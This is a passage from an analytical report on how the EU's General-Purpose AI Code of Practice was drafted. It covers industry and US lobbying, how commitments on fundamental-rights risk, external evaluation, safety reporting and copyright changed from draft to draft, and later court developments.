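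The argument about signatures has limits. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Act binds companies whether they sign or not, so the Commission did not need to make concessions to get signatures. Part of their argument relied on the Commission's power to make the Code generally valid, a power lawmakers have since removed. Article 56 also requires the Office and the AI Board to aim for codes that take due account of the interests of everyone involved, "including affected persons".

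Companies' claim to extra time is strongest on technical questions, such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. It is much weaker on copyright and on which risks companies should have to assess, because those questions are largely about whose interests should prevail, and companies have no special knowledge of that. The provider workshops covered all of these subjects, starting with the first one in October 2024. The Office could have kept the technical workshops and held joint meetings on copyright with companies and rightsholders. When the chairs announced extra workshops in March 2025, they mentioned civil society and downstream companies but not rightsholders.

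The case for letting providers see a late draft first is the weakest. They may have needed to check whether they could comply with the final wording, but the Office could have sent the same text to the whole Plenary on the same day.

### Speed and technical knowledge

Many small organisations would have struggled even with equal access. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society groups often had one or two people to follow the entire process. Deadlines for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion had arrived. The third draft came about three weeks after the date the Commission had given, and participants told the Observatory that it arrived without notice. They then had 19 days to comment. The European Writers' Council complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about a "rushed procedure". Its *EWC raises concerns of the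 Code of Practice procedures* (2025) endorsed the Observatory's findings, but the Observatory had interviewed council officials, so this isn't independent confirmation.

MediaLaws argues that the timetable favoured large organisations and shut out people who could not spend whole working days reading and commenting, such as single mothers and some disabled people. Many of the academics and independent experts presumably had no colleagues to share the reading.

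The technical subject matter was a further obstacle. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that some observers praised the process as inclusive but saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers to entry. A human rights lawyer may have a lot to say about discrimination by AI models, but to get her ideas into the Code she has to turn them into measures that an engineer can carry out and an official can check. A company with a policy team and a research department can do this in-house.

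Some organisations kept up with the drafting process. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes how the non-profit joined the Plenary sessions and all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, called the final Code "robust" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* but still asked the Commission for equal participation in later processes. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others considered leaving but stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them.

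Participants had few formal rights. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, criticised the drafting for having no legal rules of procedure. It was right that much depended on the AI Office's goodwill, since the Office itself had set the two-week comment period and promised the minutes, and Article 56 has no rule on either. But it overstated its case in claiming that member states had no oversight, because the chairs had been reporting to the AI Board since November 2024. In August 2025, Chatham House urged the Office to work with the chairs on a public report about the process, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies.

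## What pressure were the drafters under in 2025, and did it change the text?

AI companies, the US government, European politicians and campaign groups all pressed for changes to the Code in 2025. The drafters made concessions to companies, several of which they acknowledged in writing, but the best-documented ones date from December 2024, before the loudest public pressure began. The biggest dispute came in March 2025, when the chairs made it optional for companies to assess discrimination and several other risks to fundamental rights. The chairs gave legal reasons for the change, and the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act later got part of it reversed.

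### From February to July

Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the Code, five months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati take this as evidence that its refusal had little to do with the content. They argue that some people in the EU measured the Code's success by how many big technology companies signed it, so providers could get a weaker text by threatening not to sign. An American company could also refuse to sign to side with its government.

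In the same month, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that it would be a "terrible mistake" for European countries to impose tighter rules on American technology companies. The business magazine Fortune linked his speech to the new administration's general hostility to European technology rules.

The third draft had been due in the week of 17 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs had therefore probably written most of it before Vance spoke, but the delay gave them three more weeks to change it.

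The strongest response came from eight of the AI Act's negotiators, who wrote to Virkkunen on 25 March. They objected that companies' duty to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and asked her to reject the Code if necessary. The signatories included Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. Voss, Hahn and Van Sparrentak, who had questioned the selection of the chairs six months earlier, also signed.

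Benifei and other negotiators met AI Office experts on the day they sent the letter, and he told Fortune afterwards that he thought there was room for improvement. He also suspected American pressure and said it would be naive to think concessions could satisfy the Trump administration. Schaake replied two days later that the chairs looked forward to working with everyone on the final version, but she did not defend the change or promise to reverse it.

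Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the talks on 2 April. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that the group complained of industry's "exorbitant weight" in the process and of the lack of guarantees for the right to information. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information.

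The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to object to the Code. The chairs then missed the May deadline, which gave companies and governments another two months to lobby.

In early July, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Their request concerned timing more than the Code, which was about to be published. Andrews reports that the Commission refused to delay enforcement at that point. When the Code appeared on 10 July, the trade body CCIA again called for more time. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, called the text overly prescriptive but acknowledged that the chairs had streamlined the safety measures.

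A group of MEPs, including Benifei and Voss, complained of last-minute cuts to the passages on public transparency and of weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. The Future Society, the non-profit where Oueslati worked, also criticised the final text.

### What changed from draft to draft

The best evidence of who influenced what is in the second draft, where the chairs attached a short note to most commitments explaining what respondents had asked for and how the chairs had responded. The evidence for later changes is thinner and relies more on timing and participants' public statements.

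| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights risks | Large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list | Still mandatory; privacy on a second list that companies had to consider | Discrimination and privacy optional | Discrimination not among the four listed risks; fundamental rights among the types of risk companies must consider |
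| External evaluation before release | For top-tier models in general | Only if a model might add new risk or the company lacked expertise | Stricter again | Required, with exceptions for similarly safe models and where no qualified evaluator can be found |
| Safety report | To the AI Office before release; published with redactions | To the AI Office by the time of release; published, possibly as a summary | Published only where needed to manage the risks | To the AI Office by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later; summary published only where needed |

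### Did companies have to assess risks to fundamental rights?

For each risk on the mandatory list, a company had to define levels of severity, including one it would consider unacceptable, and check its model against them. It could leave out any risk on the optional list. The third draft also required companies to have a process for deciding not to release a model if their safeguards were inadequate.

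The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six mandatory risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; using AI to speed up AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation; and large-scale discrimination. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs merged AI research into the loss of human oversight, which left five. They also dropped the words "disinformation" and "misinformation" but still gave election interference as an example of manipulation.

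The loss that would most have concerned Reporters Without Borders therefore happened in December, before Vance's speech and Meta's announcement. The chairs did not explain it, and their note on the list mainly described the criteria they had added for deciding which risks were systemic.

In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination off the mandatory list of risks, and privacy and risks to democratic processes were also optional. They gave two legal reasons. First, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so they argued that the Code should cover only dangers that come from what the most advanced models can do. On this reading, bias is harmful but not a systemic risk, because much weaker models can also be biased. Second, they argued that other laws, including the Act's own rules for AI systems and the EU's data protection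 law, deal better with these risks.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), is the most detailed reply. CDT argues that the chairs read the Act too narrowly. A provider has duties on systemic risk only if its model passes a threshold, and the draft added a second test, that each risk must also follow from the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT thinks scale should count as well, because many companies build products on the same few models and a flaw in one model can spread to all the products built on it. The negotiators similarly argued in their letter that the chairs had confused the test for which models pose systemic risk with the question of which risks their providers must assess.

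CDT has good support in the text of the Act. The definition names negative effects on fundamental rights, and the preamble mentions harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy among the risks of these models. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It would be odd to make a company report such a breach without also making it look for the risk beforehand.

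The chairs' reading still deserves to be taken seriously, because the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the definition must exclude something. CDT's more persuasive argument is that discrimination can pass the chairs' own test. It cites research finding that larger models can become more prejudiced against African-American English even as they get better at understanding it. If so, some bias grows with capability. But this research covers one kind of prejudice in one language, and doesn't show how far the pattern extends.

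The argument about other laws is weaker. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no such assessment. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly bind the companies that build products on a model. A small firm that makes a recruitment tool with another company's model must manage the risk of discrimination, but it may know little about the training data and can hardly rebuild the model. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, so part of the protection the chairs relied on is missing for now.

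It is harder to establish who wanted the change. Benifei suspected the Americans, and Fortune reported that the leading US companies had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the reasons CDT quotes from the third draft are legal, with no mention of a request from providers.

Legal advice from the AI Office is at least as plausible an explanation. In the second draft, the Office added a note warning that the definition of systemic risk must apply in the same way to all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, and suggesting that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines instead. Officials were evidently uneasy in December about letting a voluntary text settle the meaning of a legal term, and the chairs listed the Office's legal advice as a feature of the drafting process. Both explanations could be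 true, since officials worried about Washington would also have had reason to prefer the narrow reading.

The final version was a compromise. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every top-tier provider must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, but when providers look for other systemic risks in their models, they must consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Considering these risks is therefore no longer optional, although providers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a particular risk is systemic.

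The law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote in *EU's general purpose AI code* that the drafters "seesawed" on the definition. The negotiators probably caused the last of these shifts. They had asked for it in writing and in person, and Benifei said after publication that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He also joined the MEPs who still thought the Code narrowed the Act. The two positions are consistent because the negotiators had asked for mandatory assessment and got a duty to consider.

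### Must outsiders test a model before its release?

Independent evaluation matters because a company has commercial reasons to find its own model safe. In the first draft of the Code, the chairs wanted the AI Office or suitable third parties to do "sufficient independent expert testing" of top-tier models before release. They left the conditions open and asked participants when testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive. They also asked how the Code should allow for the "immaturity" of the evaluation industry, so they had doubts about whether the testing was practical before any company had commented on the draft.

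The second draft limited the duty to use outside assessors to two situations. The first was when a provider could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, for instance because the model had new capabilities. The second was when the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself, as might happen with tests that require classified material. A provider that looked in good faith for a qualified outsider and found none could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

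The chairs acknowledged that this was a response to companies. Providers had told them that there were too few evaluators, that outside testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might turn into a system of approval before release. Other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. The chairs said the result responded to both sides and fit their reading of the Act's preamble. They also said companies could disagree with an evaluator's recommendations, provided they recorded the disagreement in their safety report.

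The providers' objection that there were too few qualified evaluators was reasonable. An evaluator needs expertise in a field such as biological weapons, experience of testing models, secure systems and independence from the company, and few organisations had all of these at the end of 2024. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify that someone else must do it, which is less than campaigners would have liked. The change therefore has a good practical explanation, although companies had also asked for it.

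In March 2025, after Meta's refusal and Vance's speech, the chairs strengthened the requirement for independent assessment. CDT, which disliked most of the third draft, welcomed this as a "key positive" and described a duty to obtain independent assessments throughout a model's life, starting before its release. The British technology trade association techUK (2025) also identified the use of external experts as an important part of the draft. The change suggests that American pressure was not decisive, since companies had already complained about the provision and it would have been an obvious one to weaken.

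The final text kept the duty to use outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A provider doesn't need one for a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable comparison model. It also doesn't need one if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These exceptions resemble those of December 2024, so companies kept much of what they had gained then. But companies did not get the purely voluntary arrangement some respondents had wanted.

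CDT identified a weakness in the third draft, which only required external assessors to look at risks that the provider had identified. If a company overlooked a risk or wrongly decided that it was not systemic, the assessor had no duty to point this out. This links the dispute over evaluation to the one over fundamental rights, because an optional risk that the company ignores will normally escape the independent assessor too.

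The chairs also dropped a way to measure whether outsiders could do their work. The second draft had proposed performance indicators, which the chairs called preliminary, such as giving independent assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. In the third draft, which the European Commission published, the chairs removed all such indicators and told participants not to expect them in the final Code. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The change made the Code shorter and easier to sign, but it left the AI Office with fewer fixed measures for judging whether a company was keeping its promises.

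### What must a company report before release?

The AI Office can do more about a dangerous model if it learns of the danger before millions of people are using it. The first draft required companies to send the Office a safety report "ahead of the decisions" it concerned, in particular before putting a new top-tier model on the market. The report would give the results of the company's risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.

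In the second draft, the chairs moved the report's deadline to the moment of release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. They explained that providers were concerned an earlier deadline might suggest they needed the Office's approval, so the chairs "clarified" that the report was due at release. This is the clearest case in the drafts of a change that companies asked for and got.

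The chairs also had a legal reason for moving the deadline. The Act doesn't require the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, and a voluntary code could not properly create such a requirement. But the chairs could have kept the earlier deadline and stated that a company need not wait for an answer. Moving the deadline also took away the Office's time to read the report before release, which was not necessary to address companies' concern about approval.

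The final text gave companies a little more leeway. They must complete the report before release and give the AI Office access by the time the model reaches the market, but they can delay sending the full report by up to 15 business days if they act in good faith and send an interim version. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, describes the report as due before release. That is generally correct, but it omits that the Office may receive the full report after the public has started using the model.

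The chairs did not accept every objection. They had asked companies to estimate how much computing power a training run would use before starting it, and to notify the Office if the estimate crossed the legal threshold. Some respondents worried that this would create an additional duty. The chairs kept the provision, replying that training runs are so expensive that a company is unlikely to start one without a reasonable estimate. But they added an exception for models that a company has strong reason to believe it won't sell in the EU, such as preliminary experiments.

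In another case, the companies' interest and the public's may have coincided. The first draft required a company's report to the Office to match the one it used for its own decisions. Respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision to release a model. The concern is plausible, because people write more cautiously when they know a regulator will read it. But the change also removed a safeguard against companies preparing one report for themselves and a more flattering one for the Office.

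Companies won a bigger concession on publishing their safety reports. The first draft required them to publish these reports, with sensitive information redacted. Companies told the chairs that this was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In the second draft, the chairs allowed more redaction and let companies publish documents they already produced, such as model cards, which describe a model and its test results. The chairs said they had eased the requirement "to address concerns", but didn't say they agreed that it went beyond the Act.

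The third draft required companies to publish only what was necessary for others to assess and reduce systemic risks. CDT pointed out that this made secrecy the default. The final Code kept the condition and asks for summarised versions. There is a legal case for this, since the Act requires providers to give the AI Office information about systemic risks but doesn't clearly require them to publish their safety reports. There may also be a security case, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the earlier drafts already dealt with that danger through redaction, so security can't explain why publication became the exception.

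The providers' claims about the burden are also hard to take at face value. Many of the large providers already published model cards, and companies have called new rules impossible before. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. This is a reason to ask for figures, though it doesn't prove that the providers exaggerated in 2024.

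The MEPs' complaint about last-minute cuts on transparency is harder to check. Between the third draft and the final Code, the chairs published no version with notes like those of December, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for the last changes or when the chairs made them.

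## How did legal scholars write the copyright chapter?

Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, wrote the copyright chapter. They set out what a company's copyright policy should contain and left it to the courts to decide what copyright law allows. Between March and July 2025 they strengthened several commitments but dropped the one on datasets that companies get from third parties. Neither rightsholders nor AI companies were fully satisfied, and some of the hardest questions are now before the courts.

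### The legal problem

Developers usually copy works into a dataset before training a model on them. This copying is generally illegal without a licence unless an exception applies (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In the EU, the main exception for commercial developers comes from Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790. It requires member states to allow copying for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and other information.

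The exception applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine it. The rightsholder must make this reservation "in an appropriate manner", for example by machine-readable means if the work is online. Lawyers often call the reservation an opt-out.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act builds on that rule. Providers must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". IAPP notes that the Act does not specify what this policy should contain. The directive also doesn't list the appropriate ways to opt out. A newspaper might add a sentence to its terms of use, while a photographer might embed a note in each image file. The drafters had to decide which of these signals a provider's software must look for.

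### The two professors and the Commission

Peukert, the copyright specialist of the two, was responsible for the copyright half of the first working group, with Castets-Renard as his vice-chair. According to Goethe University's *Prof. Dr. Alexander Peukert*, he practised as a lawyer in Berlin, headed the US department of a Max Planck institute for intellectual property in Munich, and has published five monographs and more than 100 articles, particularly on copyright and related fields. He chaired the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, in 2023 and 2024.

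AI companies and other participants often asked to meet the drafters individually, and the AI Office encouraged this. Peukert saw a risk of undue influence and kept a public diary of his meetings. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025, including conference talks. At least nine were meetings with AI developers, including OpenAI (twice), Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney and Hugging Face. Five were with rightsholders: the picture agency Getty Images, the German press agency dpa (twice), a confederation of music publishers and an association of scientific publishers. Rightsholders had some direct access to the person drafting the copyright rules, although they were not invited to the provider workshops.

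According to the diary, Peukert discussed the "final version" with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland between 25 and 27 June, two weeks before publication. All the company meetings it lists concerned earlier drafts. The diary covers only one drafter and one chapter, so it doesn't disprove the claim that some providers saw a late version.

The Commission was probably more influential than any of these visitors. Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, an article about Peukert's role, says the Commission's influence "can hardly be overstated". The drafters had to coordinate every draft with the Commission's hierarchy before publication, and officials sometimes gave detailed feedback. The university attributes the two-month delay mainly to this coordination, which involved the Commission's copyright department as well as the AI Office. *Our thoughts on the final version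 of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by COMMUNIA, an association that defends users' rights in copyright, blames the delay on stakeholders who pushed back against the Code. Both may have contributed, but the university was better placed to know, since one of its professors was drafting the chapter.

The chapter shrank from 11 copyright measures in the second draft to six in the third and five in the final version.

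### Measure 1.1: a written policy

A signatory must describe its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make specific people in the company responsible for it. The policy must cover every general-purpose model that the company places on the EU market.

Until the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters planned to require companies to be publicly transparent about their copyright policy. That draft only encouraged companies to publish a summary, and this did not change later. COMMUNIA called the retreat from public disclosure a missed opportunity. It is a loss for rightsholders, who can hardly check whether a company follows a policy they haven't read. The AI Office can still demand the full policy.

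### Measure 1.2: paywalls and pirate sites

This measure covers web crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their contents. Signatories must not get around paywalls or other effective technical barriers. They must also keep their crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have recognised as "persistently and repeatedly" infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU web page is supposed to link to the official lists of these sites.

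The rule on pirate sites became stricter in the last round of drafting. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) called only for "reasonable efforts" to exclude such sites. The final text requires companies to exclude them, a change that the law firm William Fry highlighted. The drafters also dropped a condition that the site must have "no substantial legitimate uses", so hosting some lawful material no longer exempts a pirate site.

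Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, objected that the measure covered only infringement "on a commercial scale", which seemed to excuse piracy without a profit motive. It also asked whether only listed sites would count as pirate sites. Under the Code, more or less only those sites count, because a court or authority must have recognised the infringement. A new copy of a blocked site could fall outside the measure for months, but copying from it would still be risky, because the mining exception applies only to works that the developer can lawfully access.

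Goethe University slightly overstates the rules' effect when it says they "preclude a Wild West approach" in which companies deliberately trained on content from well-known pirate sites. The measure applies to crawling by a company or on its behalf, so it does not clearly cover one that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books. That company would have to answer in court under ordinary copyright law.

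### Measure 1.3: opt-outs

The longest argument was over Measure 1.3, which requires signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Signatories must also identify and respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to a file.

Robots.txt works well for a newspaper that runs its own website but badly for a songwriter whose music is on a streaming service, because the service controls the file. It applies to places on the web, but many rightsholders want a signal that stays with every copy of the work. COMMUNIA made this point about music and film, and rightsholders agreed that robots.txt was not enough.

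According to COMMUNIA, the chair insisted throughout the drafting that companies could fully commit only to robots.txt, because it was the only international standard available. He offered "best efforts" for everything else, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) described the third draft in the same terms. COMMUNIA wanted a full commitment to any future machine-readable standard.

The drafters removed "best efforts" from the final text, so companies must now comply with qualifying protocols other than robots.txt. But a protocol qualifies only if a recognised standards organisation has adopted it, or if it is state-of-the-art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks that the EU is to facilitate. If robots.txt was the only standard in 2025, as the chair said, companies had little else to comply with when they signed. The value of the change depends on whether those talks,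 which will include AI companies, produce anything.

The drafters also softened the text on robots.txt. Under the March draft, signatories had to follow "any subsequent version" of the standard. Now they have to follow a new version only if the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, shows that AI companies and content owners can implement it. This protects companies from a standard they cannot apply, but it also gives them grounds to dispute any change they dislike.

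Publishers fear that if they opt out of AI training, they will disappear from Google's search results. The third draft encouraged companies with a search engine to make sure that an opt-out did not "negatively affect the findability" of the content. The final version covers only effects on indexing that result "directly" from the company's compliance with an opt-out, so in principle a page could stay in the index and still fall to the bottom of the results. Both versions only encouraged companies to act, so even the earlier one gave publishers nothing to enforce.

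COMMUNIA also complained that the drafters had left out all public disclosure commitments, including those about how companies comply with opt-outs. It seems to have misread the final text on this point. Signatories commit to telling rightsholders which crawlers they use and how these treat robots.txt. They commit to doing so "by making public such information", and to offering automatic notice of updates. In the third draft, publication was only an example of how they might inform rightsholders.

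### The measure that disappeared

AI companies also train on datasets that others have compiled. The third draft would have required the companies to make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawlers behind such a dataset had followed robots.txt. Looking at the compiler's website or emailing the compiler could have been enough, and the drafters made clear that companies did not have to check each work.

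Peukert told the last Plenary session that he was considering removing this measure because participants of every kind had criticised it. The drafters left it out of the final chapter and added a reminder that EU copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped.

The decision is understandable but unfortunate. A duty to ask a question gives rightsholders weak protection and is a nuisance for small developers who use public datasets. Without it, though, a company can meet its commitment by having its own crawlers respect opt-outs, while training on a dataset whose compiler ignored them all. Companies might have resisted a more demanding version more strongly, but it would have closed the measure's most obvious loophole.

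### Measure 1.4: output that copies

A model can reproduce parts of its training data, such as a song lyric or a page from a novel. The drafters changed their approach to this problem in every version.

- In the first draft, quoted in COMMUNIA (2024), companies had to take "reasonable downstream copyright measures" to reduce the risk that a product built on their model would generate infringing output.
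- In the second draft, the duty applied to the model itself and aimed to prevent output that was too similar to protected works.
- In the third draft, companies had to make reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising protected works to the extent that it repeatedly produced infringing output.
- In the final version, companies must use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing training content in an infringing manner.

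AI providers and civil society groups criticised the first approach. COMMUNIA thought companies could meet such a duty only with output filters, which block any output that resembles a protected work. Filters can easily block lawful quotations and parodies too, so COMMUNIA saw a risk to fundamental rights.

COMMUNIA welcomed the third draft's shift to memorisation, but the shift did not last. Peukert explained to the Plenary that memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. He had discussed a paper on memorisation with two researchers in November 2024, so he already knew about the difficulty. His solution put the legal question in the words "in an infringing manner". An engineer can measure how often a model repeats a passage word for word, but may need a lawyer to judge whether the repetition is unlawful. The final duty is also broader than the one in the third draft, because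 it applies even when the infringement is not repeated. Companies can choose their own safeguards, so some may well use the filters that COMMUNIA opposed.

Signatories' terms of use must also prohibit users from infringing copyright with the model. Developers of open-source models cannot easily do this, because free licences place very few restrictions on users. The third draft exempted these developers, but under the final text they are to warn users in the model's documentation instead.

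### Measure 1.5: complaints

Signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints that they have broken the commitments in the chapter. In the third draft, from March, a company could refuse complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In the final version, it must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless they are manifestly unfounded or it has already answered an identical complaint from the same rightsholder. A picture agency with thousands of complaints about different images is therefore better off under the final version than under the third draft.

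The procedure's weak points are that it sets no deadline and offers no internal appeal. A complaint must also be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which is hard for an author who cannot see what a company has trained on. The European Publishers Council argues in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) that a lack of evidence that a company used publishers' work doesn't prove that it did not. The training summary required elsewhere in the AI Act may help, but it will rarely mention an individual author.

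Developers had less to complain about in the end, and most of the large ones signed the chapter. The Brussels think tank Bruegel judged in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) that the changes would sustain AI growth for now but create new challenges.

### Can a code interpret copyright law?

Only courts can give a binding interpretation of copyright law, and the EU's copyright rules come from directives that each member state has put into its own law. Thirteen experts working for the AI Office had no authority to settle what those laws mean, so a critic could conclude that a copyright chapter was either pointless or an overreach.

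In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) leave the interpretation of copyright law to the national courts and "ultimately the Court of Justice of the European Union". They add that a company can follow the chapter and still break that law. Signatories must check for themselves whether the measures satisfy the national law of each member state in which they copy works. In March the drafters had included only a short statement that the section did not affect copyright law, so they evidently became more careful.

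On this view, the chapter interprets the AI Act's duty to have a policy and does not change copyright law. Suppose a publisher's terms of use forbid mining its articles, but the publisher doesn't change its robots.txt file. A company whose crawler copies the articles may still comply with the Code, but a court would decide whether it has infringed the publisher's rights. The drafters state that rightsholders may opt out in any appropriate manner.

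The separation is sound in law but less clear in practice. The drafters could not tell companies which opt-outs to look for without some idea of which ones count. Goethe University notes that the AI Office will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code. Engineers will therefore build crawlers that recognise the signals in the Code, and a rightsholder who uses another signal may have to sue. The drafters avoided other questions where they could. For example, they refer to "text and data mining" and "the training of" models side by side, without saying whether training is a form of mining.

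At a conference in Glasgow in May 2025, Peukert discussed the Code with the American copyright professor Pamela Samuelson. The programme, published by CREATe (2025), gave the session the alternative title "The future governance of copyright".

The drafters had no better option than to write the chapter without waiting for a court ruling. The Code was due in May 2025, and no court referred a case on generative AI to the Court of Justice until 3 April that year. If the drafters had waited, each company would have followed its own reading of the law in the meantime. But signatories got less legal certainty on copyright than the Commission's general promise suggested. The Code gives them an agreed way to show the AI Office that they have a copyright policy, but it does not protect them if an author sues them.

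### What the courts have said since

National courts have disagreed about what makes an opt-out machine-readable. In a case against LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets, a lower court in Hamburg suggested that a sentence in ordinary language could be enough if technology existed to detect it. The appeal court rejected this. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, it held that machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, not just detect it, and that the claimant had not shown that machines could do this in 2021. This fits the Code's focus on technical protocols. But the date matters, because language models in 2026 can interpret a sentence in a website's terms far better than software could in 2021.

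The case referred in April 2025 is *Like Company v Google*. A Hungarian company that runs news websites claims that Google's chatbot Gemini reused its articles without permission, including one about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The European Copyright Society, which Peukert had chaired, called the case "factually murky" in its comment and urged the Court to be cautious.

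Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, report for Reuters that the Court is not bound by such opinions but follows most of them. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. He still discussed those questions at length and warned that some of his views on them were provisional.

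In his view, training involves copying, but the mining exception generally allows it. *AI And Copyright* (2026), a summary by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, lists the conditions: the developer must have lawful access, the rightsholder must not have opted out, and the copying must not unreasonably harm rightsholders. His view supports the basis of the copyright chapter, because if the exception did not cover training, companies would need licences in advance and a commitment to respect opt-outs would be of little use. Google's spokesperson welcomed the finding that EU law permits training on "publicly available information", but did not mention the conditions.

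The opinion may be less favorable to companies on the form an opt-out can take. The European Publishers Council, an interested party, reads it as supporting clear opt-outs in website terms, including those written in ordinary language. That reading goes further than the Hamburg appeal court did. If the Court of Justice adopted it, a provider could follow robots.txt and every other protocol in the Code and still infringe the rights of publishers who had opted out in ordinary language.

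Szpunar spent more time on chatbots that fetch an article live to answer a question. He thinks this can infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he would hold the provider responsible if the infringement is part of its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

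That resembles Measure 1.4, but the chapter covers little of this practice. Its rules on paywalls and opt-outs apply to crawling for mining and training, and its rule on output concerns "training content", so they don't cover an article that a chatbot retrieves after its model has finished training. Publishers who lose readers to AI answers therefore get little help from the chapter. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that they may not get much from the opinion either, since Szpunar thought the Hungarian company's one example probably did not infringe. Gemini had invented most of the details in its summary, including the size of the dolphins' pool.

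The European Parliament has voted on an own-initiative report on copyright and generative AI. Such reports can call for new laws but do not bind companies or courts. The Court of Justice was expected to rule in the months after Szpunar's opinion. If the Court follows his advice and leaves the questions about training unanswered, national courts will have to keep deciding what counts as a valid opt-out.

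## How did the Commission and the member states judge the Code?

The Commission and the AI Board both found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, 22 days after the experts handed it in. They had to decide whether the text covered the Act's duties, a narrower question than whether it was a good code. The independent experts had no formal role after that. The AI Office and the companies that signed now work out together what the commitments mean in practice.

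### The test in Article 56

Article 56 originally required both the Commission and the Board to assess whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish the result. The Commission could then have given the Code "general validity", but only after a vote by representatives of the member states. The Act did not explain what general validity would mean for a company that had refused to sign. The Digital Omnibus has since removed the option.

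The Digital Omnibus also changed who assesses the Code. The amended article, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the assessment to the Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". In 2025 the Commission and the Board could in theory have published opposite assessments of the Code. Now the Board can object, but the Commission decides. Both still monitor whether the Code achieves its aims.

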